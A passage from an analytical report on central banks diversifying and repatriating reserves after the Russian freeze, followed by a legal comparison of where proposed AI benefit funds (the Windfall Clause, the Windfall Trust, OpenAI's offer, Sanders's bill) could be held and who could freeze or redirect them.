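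High prices can also discourage purchases. The World Gold Council's *Central bank net purchases surged in Q4, up 6% q/q to 230t* linked the slower buying of 2025 to greater caution among central banks whose existing gold had risen so much in value.

### What reserve managers told the surveys

OMFIF surveyed 74 central banks and 16 public pension and sovereign wealth funds for its 2026 report, according to 金融界's *OMFIF发布报告，覆盖资产超10万亿，全球央行首次计划净减持美元* (2026). In OMFIF's *Dollar alternatives* (2026), more central banks planned to cut their dollar holdings than to add to them, by a margin of 3 percent of respondents, or 8 percent over a ten-year horizon. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports that 5 percent planned to buy more dollars, 16 percent more euros and 32 percent more gold.

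In an earlier OMFIF survey, a net 6 percent of central banks already expected to hold fewer dollars in ten years, according to The News International's *US dollar to maintain dominance over next decade, say central banks*. The ten-year result was therefore not new, although Reuters' *For first time, more central banks are set to shrink dollar holdings* (2026) presented it as a first. The short-term result is new, but small. No central bank in the 2026 survey expected to reduce its total foreign exchange reserves (OMFIF's *The dollar is unsinkable for the foreseeable future* (2026)).

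Central Banking's *Trends in reserve management 2026* (2026) comes closer to the question of custody. The trade publisher surveyed 101 central banks between January and early March 2026, in a series sponsored by the bank HSBC. Of 69 that take geopolitical risk into account, 57 had changed something because of it in the previous year:

- 28 had changed the issuers whose debt they buy.
- 22 had changed their allocation to gold.
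- 18 had changed currencies.
- 10 had changed the location of their assets, and another 23 were considering it.
- 9 had changed custodians, compared with 5 of 52 a year earlier.

Moving assets was one of the less common responses, though it was the one most central banks were considering. The answers are anonymous, and the survey does not show where the assets went. A move from New York to Frankfurt counts as a change of location, but the assets would still be under the jurisdiction of the governments that froze Russia's. One manager in the Americas recommended avoiding transactions that might later be sanctioned, so at least some of these central banks have the Russian case, or a similar one, in mind.

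### Where central banks store their gold

YouGov surveyed 76 central banks for the World Gold Council between 5 February and 19 May 2026. According to the Council's *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026), 9 percent said they had increased domestic storage of gold in the past year, up from 5 percent in the previous survey, and 10 percent said they had spread their gold over more foreign locations, up from 2 percent. The 9 and 10 percent shares each represent only seven or eight central banks.

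The same survey also appears to show gold leaving the big Western vaults. The share of central banks storing gold at the Bank of England fell from 64 to 57 percent, and at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 17 to 14 percent, according to Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months*. But the share storing gold at home fell as well. The Council points out that 20 percent of respondents preferred not to say where their gold was, up from 8 percent, which may have lowered all the other figures. If those respondents are left out, most of the decline disappears:

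| Where respondents store gold | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Those who answered, 2025 | Those who answered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 64% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| At home | 59% | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| New York Fed | 17% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Swiss National Bank | 12% | 6% | 13% | 8% |

The growing secrecy is perhaps more interesting, because a central bank that is quietly bringing its gold home has good reason not to answer. The survey may therefore miss the banks that have moved the most gold.

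The evidence is firmer for India. The Reserve Bank of India reported keeping 296 of its 760 tonnes of gold at home in March 2022, and 576 of 880 tonnes in September 2025. Its holdings with the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements fell by more than 160 tonnes, so it brought gold home as well as buying more. India was not under Western sanctions, but its large purchases of Russian oil gave it reason to think about them.

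Not every move of this kind is a response to the freeze. France was one of the governments that froze Russia's reserves, but its central bank sold gold stored in the United States and bought the same amount in Europe, according to a UBS analyst quoted in index.vn's *Why central banks are boosting domestic gold reserves in 2026* (2026).

### Studies of sanctions and reserves

*Gold as International Reserves*, a 2023 IMF working paper by Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, compared the share of gold in countries' reserves over several decades, using regressions to separate the effect of sanctions from other influences. Sanctions by the United States, the EU, Britain or Japan were associated with a higher gold share. There was some evidence that joint sanctions had a larger effect, presumably because a country sanctioned by only one of these powers can move its reserves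 into another's currency. The paper also identified 14 countries that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage points over two decades, all of them emerging economies.

The European Central Bank reported in June 2025 that, in five of the ten largest annual increases in gold's share of any country's reserves since 1999, the country had come under sanctions that year or the year before. Since the end of 2021, gold's share had also risen more in countries politically close to China and Russia. But sanctions can raise gold's share even if a country buys no gold. A sanctioned government often has to spend its dollars and euros to pay for imports, so the gold it keeps makes up more of its remaining reserves.

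In *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves* (2024), Linda Goldberg and Oliver Hannaoui of the New York Fed used estimates for individual countries to break down the fall in the dollar's share of worldwide reserves, which was about seven percentage points between 2015 and 2021. The dollar's share rose in 31 of the 55 countries. A few countries with very large reserves accounted for the worldwide fall, some because they bought fewer dollars and others because their reserves grew quickly and had a smaller share in dollars to begin with.

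Together these studies suggest that states that expect Western sanctions respond, mainly by buying gold, while most others carry on much as before. The 2023 and 2024 papers rely mostly on data from before the freeze, when no one had blocked the reserves of an economy as large as Russia's, so they may understate how strongly a state like China would respond now.

### Whether the change will last

Gold in a domestic vault is the best evidence of a lasting change, because a central bank that has paid to move and guard it is unlikely to send it back. Buying from local mines also keeps gold out of foreign custody, and just over half of the emerging-market central banks in the World Gold Council's survey had a programme for doing this. Emerging-market central banks are also more concerned about geopolitical risk. In the World Gold Council's *Strategic considerations in gold reserves management*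 (2026), 45 of 53 considered gold's value as a hedge against this risk relevant to holding it, compared with 9 of 16 central banks in advanced economies.

But gold pays no interest and cannot replace the bonds that a central bank sells to support its currency, and the largest markets for those bonds are in dollars and euros. The yuan makes up only about 2 percent of the world's reserves, down from the nearly 3 percent the IMF reported in early 2022, even though it is the obvious alternative for a state that fears Western custodians. China restricts capital movements, and a central bank that keeps its money there risks a Chinese freeze instead of a Western one.

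Foreigners also kept lending to the US government. Their holdings of its debt grew from $7.7 trillion at the end of 2021 to more than $9 trillion in late 2025, according to US Treasury data. China's recorded holdings fell from just over $1 trillion to about $700 billion, but this may not be strong evidence for the prediction, because the data often record the custodian's country rather than the owner's. Belgium's figure, which includes what investors worldwide hold through Euroclear Bank, roughly doubled over the same period to more than $450 billion. Some analysts think part of China's holdings is there. If so, China has protected some of its dollars against the United States by placing them under EU jurisdiction, much as Russia did before 2022.

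The freeze probably added to a shift that had already begun. It made gold more attractive and encouraged some states to bring their gold home, but it did not give them another place to keep most of their reserves.

### Whether investors are leaving Euroclear

Urbain, Euroclear's chief executive, is more worried. She told *Le Soir* in November 2026 that many investors now wonder whether Europe is "still capable of upholding the rule of law" (translated in Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets*, 2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, presented this question as definite doubt in its headline. According to the same report, she also said that international investors continued to trust European markets because their laws were predictable and protected property, and she did not describe any withdrawals.

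The flows do not show large investors leaving European custody. The Euroclear group held €37.6 trillion for clients at the end of 2021 and more than €45 trillion in mid-2026. Rising share prices account for some of that growth, so Belgium's Treasury holdings and the new demand for euros are better evidence that large investors still accept European custody.

Even so, an outsider could not easily tell from these totals whether a few central banks had left. A €50 billion withdrawal would remove about 0.1 percent of what Euroclear holds, less than changes in bond prices could add or subtract in an ordinary week, and Euroclear's published totals do not separate central banks from its other clients.

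Some central banks might also leave only after a confiscation, and the calm of the past five years is weak evidence of what they would do after one.

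## Proposals for AI benefit funds, 2020 to 2026

A central bank that distrusts foreign custodians can buy gold and keep it at home. The AI benefit funds proposed since 2020 would not have that choice, because they would depend on the profits or shares of a few large companies, most of them American. Their designers have written much more about who should receive the money than about who would hold it.

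### The Windfall Clause

The earliest of these proposals, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), suggested that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. A company would sign while a windfall was still unlikely and the promise cost it little. The paper set the threshold at around 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and found no company in history that had earned that much.

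Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion in a year and one company makes $2 trillion in profit. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10 percent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more.

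The money would go to a "distributor", the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible systems for distributing the money but did not choose one. They thought the distributor should probably serve the whole world, and they listed ways to hold it to account, such as electing its decision-makers or letting individuals sue over mismanagement.

Until a company earned a windfall, the distributor would have little or nothing for a government to freeze. But the distributor would depend on the company being willing to pay, or on a court being willing to make it pay. Iran, for example, promised to keep refilling the Security Account for American claimants but stopped after about a decade.

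A shareholder might also try to stop the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable and take as a guide the federal limit on tax deductions, which is 10 percent of a company's taxable income. The payment in the example is slightly above 10 percent of profit, and at higher profits it would be well above. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause has a low expected cost for a company because a windfall is so unlikely. That is a good answer for a company signing in 2020, but it gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. No major AI company is known to have signed.

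A contract also cannot bind the company's government. The United States could forbid an American company to pay a foreign distributor, much as the EU forbade Euroclear Bank to carry out the Russian central bank's orders.

### The Windfall Trust

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, began designing an organisation that could receive such payments. By late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate non-profit, the Windfall Trust. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* asks whether a fund could belong "to all of humanity", with everyone born on Earth entitled to a share. The fund would pay the poorest people first and gradually build up a minimum income for everyone.

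In *The Missing Institution*, the trust's founding researcher, Anna Yelizarova, considers the original clause insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and wanted to count the profits of a company's whole corporate group. They also suggested a version in which the company would issue shares to a non-profit once its profits or market value passed a threshold. Yelizarova likes the idea of shares, which give the fund a legal claim on future value that is harder to evade. But the fund would have to obtain them before anyone knows which companies will profit most. Her other possible sources of money are payments from companies that replace many workers with AI, and national taxes that governments pass on to an international fund.

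She compares two existing funds that differ in what the recipients own. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, but residents have no ownership rights in the fund and the state can cut the payment. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law entitles them to the money, and each child's share stays in trust until adulthood.

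Yelizarova wants a global dividend to give people durable claims like those the Cherokee have. But the Cherokee have a government that can write such claims into law and courts that can enforce them. Humanity has neither, and it cannot hold an account itself, so a trustee, foundation or company would own the assets and owe duties to the beneficiaries. A court in one country would interpret those duties.

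An early project summary from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, listed legal forms to study: a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Gibraltar company, a Singapore company and a waqf, which is a perpetual trust under Islamic law. The summary estimated that a prototype would take a year and that something more sophisticated would take more than five.

The trust's more recent work has been about what the public wants. In 2026 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations about AI, on an international consultation about sharing AI wealth. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the consultation. The trust is not known to have chosen a legal form or a custodian for the fund.

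### OpenAI's paper and the offer of shares

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas, which The Next Web covered the same day in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). One idea was a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar in 2021, with large companies contributing shares.

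Under OpenAI's proposal, policymakers and AI companies would decide together "how to best seed the fund", according to a passage quoted by Futurism. The fund could then invest in diversified, long-term assets, including AI companies and businesses that use AI. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper. In August it awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop such ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

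Diversification would reduce the fund's dependence on a few companies, but it could add a custody problem. A fund with only American shares could keep everything in the United States. If it also bought foreign shares and bonds, it would need foreign depositories, and another government could block the assets held there, as happened to Libya's sovereign wealth fund.

On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that a government stake in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public" and make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). People in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Axios calculated that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and pointed out that the government would then gain financially from helping the company grow. The government would also be responsible for regulating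 that company.

In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about a public ownership deal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1 to 5 percent. OpenAI would donate the shares. It had been discussing the plan with White House officials for more than a year.

The administration had not agreed on who should own such shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. The choice matters because shares in a sovereign fund would belong to the government, and a later president or Congress could find other uses for them. Money or shares already in a child's own account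 would be private property, which the US constitution forbids the government to take without compensation.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury already accepts large gifts of shares for Trump Accounts, but only if the shares are publicly traded. OpenAI was still private when it made its offer, so it would have needed a different arrangement.

It is also unclear how a small stake would produce money to hand out. AI companies tend to spend their profits on growth, and an analyst quoted in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". The fund could sell shares to raise cash, but it would then have less of the companies' future growth to share.

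No voting terms for the OpenAI stake are public. When the US government took almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Even without such a limit, 5 percent of OpenAI's votes would rarely let the government decide anything, and it has stronger ways to influence an AI company, such as export controls and government contracts.

### Sanders's bill

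Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, wants a much larger stake and would make it compulsory. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and other equipment for them, or advanced robotics. They would pay in new shares until the government owned half of each company.

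A company worth $1 trillion with 100 shares would issue another 100 shares to the government and receive nothing for them. The old shareholders would still have their 100 shares, but these would now be half the company and worth $500 billion. If the company later gave ten new shares to its employees, it would have to issue ten more to the government. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business.

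The shares would go into a trust fund in the US Treasury. A seven-member commission, also in the Treasury, would manage the fund, cast all its votes and put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Companies would have to issue the new shares in proportion to each existing class, so a founder with special voting shares could not keep control by giving the government ordinary ones. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. It would publish its votes every quarter.

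The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even against the financial interests of the company and its other shareholders. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that government directors would have bad incentives and slow innovation. Supporters of the bill may accept slower innovation in exchange for safety, and Sanders has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. But a cautious vote could lower the value of the shares that fund the dividend, and the people who receive it would bear part of that loss.

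The president would appoint the commissioners for five years, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss commissioners for other reasons. The press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes the candidates as coming from a bipartisan list. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up four lists of candidates and the speaker of the House would draw up three. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven. They would have to consult senior members of the other party on five of them, and no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

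Sanders's office also promises more about the money than the bill guarantees. It estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent annual dividend could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5 percent a year. Congress would have to vote for the money, and could use it for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

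The payments also could not require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would normally have to come from company dividends. The fund would own half of each company and so receive half of every dividend. For it to collect $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, roughly what all S&P 500 companies paid in 2025.

### What had been agreed by December 2026

None of these plans is known to have become law or a signed agreement by early December 2026. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a US sovereign wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that none existed. OpenAI's offer was still in early talks when it became public in July.

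Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists. He had no cosponsors at that point, and Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The table compares the terms. "Open" marks a point on which no settled terms are public.

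| | Windfall Clause | Windfall Trust | OpenAI's paper | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Cash from profits | Open: profits, shares or taxes | Open | 1 to 5% of OpenAI's shares | Half the shares of large AI companies |
| Who owns it in law | The distributor | Open: "all of humanity" is the aim | Open | Open: the government, or individual children | The US government |
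| Who holds it | The distributor, in one of three sketched systems | Open | Open | Open | The US Treasury |
| Who votes the shares | The basic version has no shares | Open | Open | Open | A commission of seven |
| Who can change the rules | The company and the distributor together, unless the contract provides otherwise | Open | Open | Open | Congress |
| Who is paid | Probably people worldwide | Everyone on Earth, the poorest first | Every US citizen | The American public | People in the United States, as Congress decides |

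Only Sanders's bill includes an answer to every question, mostly because legislation has to specify these details. The proposals with the widest aims give the least detail about ownership and custody.

### Why national and global funds face different risks

A national fund such as Sanders's would face little risk from foreign governments, since the companies, the Treasury and the recipients would all be in the United States. The main risk would be the American government. A trust fund in the US budget is a government account, and Congress can change its terms by passing another law. In 1960 the Supreme Court held that workers who had paid Social Security taxes had no property right to their future benefits. People expecting an AI dividend that Congress had to approve every year would have an even weaker claim.

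State immunity and the law of countermeasures have protected Russia's reserves from confiscation, but they would not stop a government from spending its own AI benefit fund on something else.

Voters have some protection because they can punish a government that does so. But Alaskans elect the legislators who set their dividend, and it still fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Elections also bring in politicians with different plans for the shares. Mueller reported in October 2026 that progressives were already considering how to use government stakes in private companies for their own goals, looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election (*Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

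People who depended on a global fund would have no vote in the place that held it. A Kenyan farmer who was owed money by a fund in Guernsey or New York, for example, could not vote against the legislators who froze it. Afghans have been in much the same position since their central bank lost control of its reserves in 2021.

A global fund might have less legal protection than the Bank of Russia. Immunity covers states and their central banks, but not a private trust for humanity. Without a treaty or a special law, the government of the country where the fund kept its assets could tax, freeze or confiscate them without breaching any state's immunity. Anyone with a court judgment against the fund could also try to seize its assets, and would not face the immunity that defeated the claims on Afghanistan's reserves in 2023.

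The fund also could not escape American power just by choosing a custodian in another country. If a Guernsey trust owned 10 percent of an American AI company on behalf of the whole world and Congress passed Sanders's bill, the company would double its number of shares and give the new ones to the US government. The trust's stake would fall to 5 percent without any action in Guernsey. American sanctions would also affect who received the money. A fund for everyone on Earth would owe payments to people in Iran and North Korea, and a bank could not make many of those payments in dollars without American permission.

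The case for paying people worldwide is still strong, and the opening findings of Sanders's bill support part of it. They describe AI as built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and conclude that the wealth it creates must benefit humanity, but the bill would pay only people in the United States. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* argues that the same reasoning supports a global fund. Congress could add foreign recipients to an American fund, but they could not vote, so they would be the easiest to drop when money was short.

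## Where an AI benefit fund could be held, and who would control it

O'Keefe and colleagues say that any system for distributing an AI windfall should spend the money effectively, have political legitimacy, be acceptable to AI companies and resist improper influence. Resisting influence depends largely on where the fund keeps its assets, which the proposals for a global fund do not specify. No author appears to have applied the Russian freeze to this question, so the comparison below is an inference from the earlier cases and the laws and treaties that would apply in each place.

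### Why the asset matters

If a Delaware company such as OpenAI gave shares to a foundation in Geneva, Delaware law would still treat the ownership of those shares as being in Delaware. Section 169 of the Delaware General Corporation Law applies this rule to title, attachment and court jurisdiction, but not to tax. Keeping the share certificates in a Swiss vault would not change this. A Delaware company can issue shares without certificates, may not issue certificates that belong to whoever holds them, and can replace a certificate that its owner has lost.

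A court elsewhere might not follow the Delaware rule. In a tax judgment available on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court wrote that intangible property "can have no location in space". But shareholders need the company to count their votes and pay their dividends, and an American company must obey American law wherever its shareholders live. The US government could order the company to withhold the foundation's dividends, and would not need to contact anyone in Switzerland to do so.

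Section 721 of the Defense Production Act also lets the president block or undo some foreign investments that threaten national security. A passive 5 percent stake might escape review, but a seat on the board of an AI company probably would not. Moving the company abroad might not help either, because Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would still tax it if its management stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

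The company has some power of its own because its directors decide whether to pay a dividend. The foundation would lose the right to vote its shares if the company controlled it.

Where the account is held does matter to private creditors. Under the commercial code that Delaware shares with other states, a creditor who wants shares in a customer's account generally has to act against the institution that keeps the account. If the institution is a Swiss bank, a Swiss court would probably have to help. But most shares traded on American exchanges are held at the Depository Trust Company in New York, so the Swiss bank would normally hold them through an American institution, much as Clearstream held Iran's bonds at Citibank.

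Other assets depend on other governments:

| Asset | Where the fund keeps it | Governments with direct power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a Delaware company | A Swiss bank | The United States, through the company, and Switzerland |
| A dollar deposit | A Singapore bank | Singapore, and the United States when dollars pass through American banks |
| A German government bond | A Swiss bank | Switzerland, and Germany and the EU through the debtor and the depository |
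| Gold | A vault in Singapore | Singapore |

Gold has the fewest points of control, but a fund that pays people every year would have to keep selling it.

The effect of a long freeze also depends on the type of asset. Almost all of Russia's frozen securities matured into cash, in at least eight currencies according to Zelikow (2024). Shares never mature, so a frozen block of them would stay in the fund's account, and only the dividends would build up as cash that the custodian owed the fund.

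To protect a fund from the American government, its managers would therefore have to sell its American shares and buy other assets. If they sold 5 percent of the remaining shares each year, the fund would still have about 60 percent of them after ten years. Selling faster would reduce its exposure to the United States sooner, but the public would get less of any later growth in the AI companies.

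### Who would have power in each place

The table applies to a fund's cash and bonds. Redirecting means sending the money to different recipients or using it for another purpose.

| Arrangement | Who can freeze the fund | Who can redirect it | Who releases payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private trust in the company's home state | The president, if foreigners have an interest in it, or Congress | Congress or a court, within constitutional limits | The trustees, through an American bank |
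| A foundation in a third state | That state's government | Its parliament, or the authorities that supervise foundations | The trustees, through a local bank |
| An international body | The body itself | Whoever has that power under the trust agreement | The body, acting as trustee |
| Accounts in several states | Each state, for the part in its territory | Each state, for its own part | The trustees, through each custodian |
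| The beneficiary states | Each government, and any foreign state where it keeps its part | Each government | Each government |

### The company's home state

One clear advantage of keeping American shares with an American custodian is that no second government can freeze them. The fund would already depend on the United States because the companies are American, and a custodian in New York would add little to that dependence.

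The president's main power over the fund would come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Carter used against Iran. The act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could therefore use it against a fund for everyone on Earth, since foreigners would have an interest in the fund's property, but normally not against a fund for Americans alone.

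Congress could go further and order the trust to pay different people. A private trust, unlike a government account, would at least have the Constitution's protection against the taking of property without compensation. In a 1931 case brought by a Russian shipping company, the Supreme Court held that this protection also covers foreigners whose countries are not at war with the United States. But American courts have generally not treated a freeze as a taking, so a fund could lose the use of its money for years without compensation.

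If the trust were a charity, a state attorney general could sue trustees who misused the money. A court could also change the trust's purpose if the original one became impossible.

### A third state

A foundation in Switzerland or Singapore would hold its cash and foreign bonds outside direct American control, but under the control of a government that neither the AI company nor most beneficiaries could influence.

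Switzerland's Embargo Act of 2002 allows it to adopt sanctions that the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or its main trading partners have ordered. It does not have to follow its trading partners, but in 2022 it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. By 7 April it had frozen about $8 billion in Russian assets, according to Fortune (2022). Swiss neutrality therefore gave little protection to owners the EU had sanctioned.

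Singapore's Financial Services and Markets Act of 2022 lets the Monetary Authority of Singapore order freezes that carry out UN Security Council decisions, and Singapore rarely imposes sanctions the Council has not ordered. It made an exception in March 2022, when it barred its financial institutions from dealing with four Russian banks and from helping Russia's government and central bank raise money, but it did not freeze the central bank's reserves. On this evidence, Singapore is somewhat less likely than Switzerland to join a Western freeze, but a fund there would still need American banks for most dollar payments.

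A private fund would have no state immunity in either country, but confiscating its property would still be difficult. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that governments had no legal basis for confiscating Russian oligarchs' frozen property unless it was linked to crime. The same protection would probably cover a foundation that had done nothing wrong, but it would not prevent governments from freezing the foundation's property.

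Swiss authorities could also change the foundation's purpose. Article 86 of the Swiss Civil Code lets them do this if changed circumstances mean that the purpose no longer serves the founder's intentions. The article is meant for foundations with outdated purposes, but the purpose of an AI fund intended to last a century might well become outdated.

The foundation could ask its host country for legal immunity as further protection. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) is the legal basis for granting privileges and immunities to international bodies in Switzerland. LALIVE's *Quick Answers on State Immunity* (2026) explains that international organisations are generally immune from the Swiss courts under their agreements with the government. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a useful model because it is a Swiss foundation with such an agreement. Singapore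 can grant immunities by order under its International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act, as it did in 2020 for the Bank for International Settlements.

An AI fund would have to negotiate such an agreement before it became rich. Switzerland or Singapore might promise not to freeze a new international organisation's assets in order to attract it, but would be less willing to promise this to a fund that already owned a large part of the AI industry.

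A fund may not be able to keep its custodian, even if it chose carefully. Kramp-Karrenbauer and colleagues want the EU to move Russia's accounts to a new custodian without Russia's consent, and a host state could try the same with an AI benefit fund.

### The Bank for International Settlements

Governments created the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 1930 to handle Germany's First World War reparations. Its statutes still allow it to act as a trustee for international payments, and it has much stronger legal protection than an ordinary Swiss bank.

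The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes deposits at the BIS immune from expropriation, seizure, confiscation and similar measures "in time of peace and in time of war". Switzerland promised the other founding governments that it would not change the charter without their agreement. The BIS's statutes also override any conflicting Swiss laws, including those parliament passes later. Disputes between Switzerland and the BIS about the charter go to an international tribunal.

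The 1987 headquarters agreement, reprinted in the BIS's *Textes fondamentaux* (2019), adds that nobody may attach or block deposits without the BIS's consent. Article 25 weakens this protection by preserving the Swiss government's right to take precautions for the country's security, although the government must consult the BIS about protecting the bank's interests. The agreement also describes blocking as a way of enforcing or securing a claim, so a Swiss lawyer could argue that the protection does not cover a sanctions ban.

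China accepted clearer wording for the BIS's office in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Host Country Agreement Between the Government of the People’s Republic of China* (2001) protects deposits from any "freeze" by "executive, judicial or legislative action". An AI fund negotiating its own agreement should ask for this wording.

These immunities protect deposits from outsiders, so they did not help Russia's central bank when the BIS itself suspended the bank's access to all BIS services on 10 March 2022. Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022) quotes a spokesperson who said the BIS was following sanctions "as applicable". A spokeswoman said the BIS would not be "an avenue for sanctions to be circumvented", according to Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022). The BIS did not explain in either statement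 whether it considered itself legally bound by the sanctions or chose to comply.

The decision is less surprising given who sits on the BIS's board. The central bank governors of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States have permanent seats, and all six countries took part in the freeze. A depositor can sue the BIS over a banking contract unless the two have agreed to arbitration, so a fund would have some remedy if the BIS refused to pay. But the people waiting for the fund's money would not be parties to the contract.

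Under Article 19 of the BIS's statutes, a central bank can also block a BIS operation in its currency by objecting beforehand. The Federal Reserve could therefore keep an AI fund from investing in dollars through the BIS. Once it has let money in, it normally cannot use this article to stop a withdrawal, unless it reserved that right at the start.

The BIS also needs protection for its assets in other countries. A 1936 protocol, which many governments have joined, covers assets that the BIS deposits with third parties. The BIS also lists agreements or immunity orders with nine countries where it has offices, but the United States is not one of them.

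The BIS is a poor place to keep shares. Its statutes allow it to buy and sell securities "other than shares" and forbid it to acquire a controlling interest in a business. It could perhaps hold a small stake under a special trust agreement, but it could hardly hold half of every large American AI company. It is better suited to holding cash, which it does for the Afghan Fund, so another custodian would have to hold the shares.

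### The World Bank

The World Bank has more experience holding money for a public purpose. For example, it holds contributions to the Global Fund as trustee.

The 1944 text of the World Bank's founding agreement protects the "property and assets of the Bank" from confiscation or any other seizure "by executive or legislative action". The BIS charter also mentions funds that others have entrusted to the BIS. Lawyers setting up an AI fund at the World Bank would need to make sure that the money counted as the bank's property for this purpose, while keeping it separate from the bank's own debts.

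The World Bank's immunity would not stop the Bank itself from withholding the money. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the Bank stopped payments from a trust fund it ran for Afghanistan's reconstruction. That December, the fund's donors agreed to redirect $280 million to two UN agencies working in the country. Afghans probably benefited, but the donors made the decision. Companies that contributed to an AI fund might expect similar rights, and the trust agreement would have to rule them out if the public was supposed to control the fund.

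The founding agreement also bars member states, and anyone whose claim derives from one, from suing the World Bank. Nearly every country is a member. If the bank stopped paying Kenyans, Kenya's government could complain to the bank's directors or vote against them, but could not take the case to an ordinary court. The United States has the largest share of the votes, about 16 percent.

An international body can protect a fund from its host state and from private creditors better than a commercial custodian can, but its immunity also makes the body harder for beneficiaries to challenge. For a global fund, the best arrangement is probably a new treaty that gives the body its immunities and creates a tribunal where beneficiaries can sue it.

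### The beneficiary states

A global fund could instead divide its assets among governments, each holding its own people's share. Kenyans could then vote against politicians who misused their money. A freeze aimed at one country would leave other countries' shares untouched, and a dispute about who governed Venezuela would affect only Venezuelans.

State immunity would protect these assets abroad, especially if central banks held them, but the UN convention on state immunity is not yet in force. LALIVE counted 22 of the 30 ratifications the convention needs.

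Many governments would still choose the same few custodians. If 150 of them kept their shares of the fund at Euroclear Bank, all those shares would be in one jurisdiction, and an EU regulation could freeze any or all of them. A country could avoid this risk only by holding assets in its own territory, such as gold or claims on local borrowers, but a poor country might not have enough safe local investments for its share.

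The larger danger to a fund is its own government. A Hoover Institution analysis describes how Canada protects a large public fund. The fund's board, not elected officials, appoints its managers and sets its investment policy. Its assets are legally separate from the government's other money, and changing the law that governs it requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, is among the best run in the world, but Norwegian politicians still argue about which companies it should exclude.

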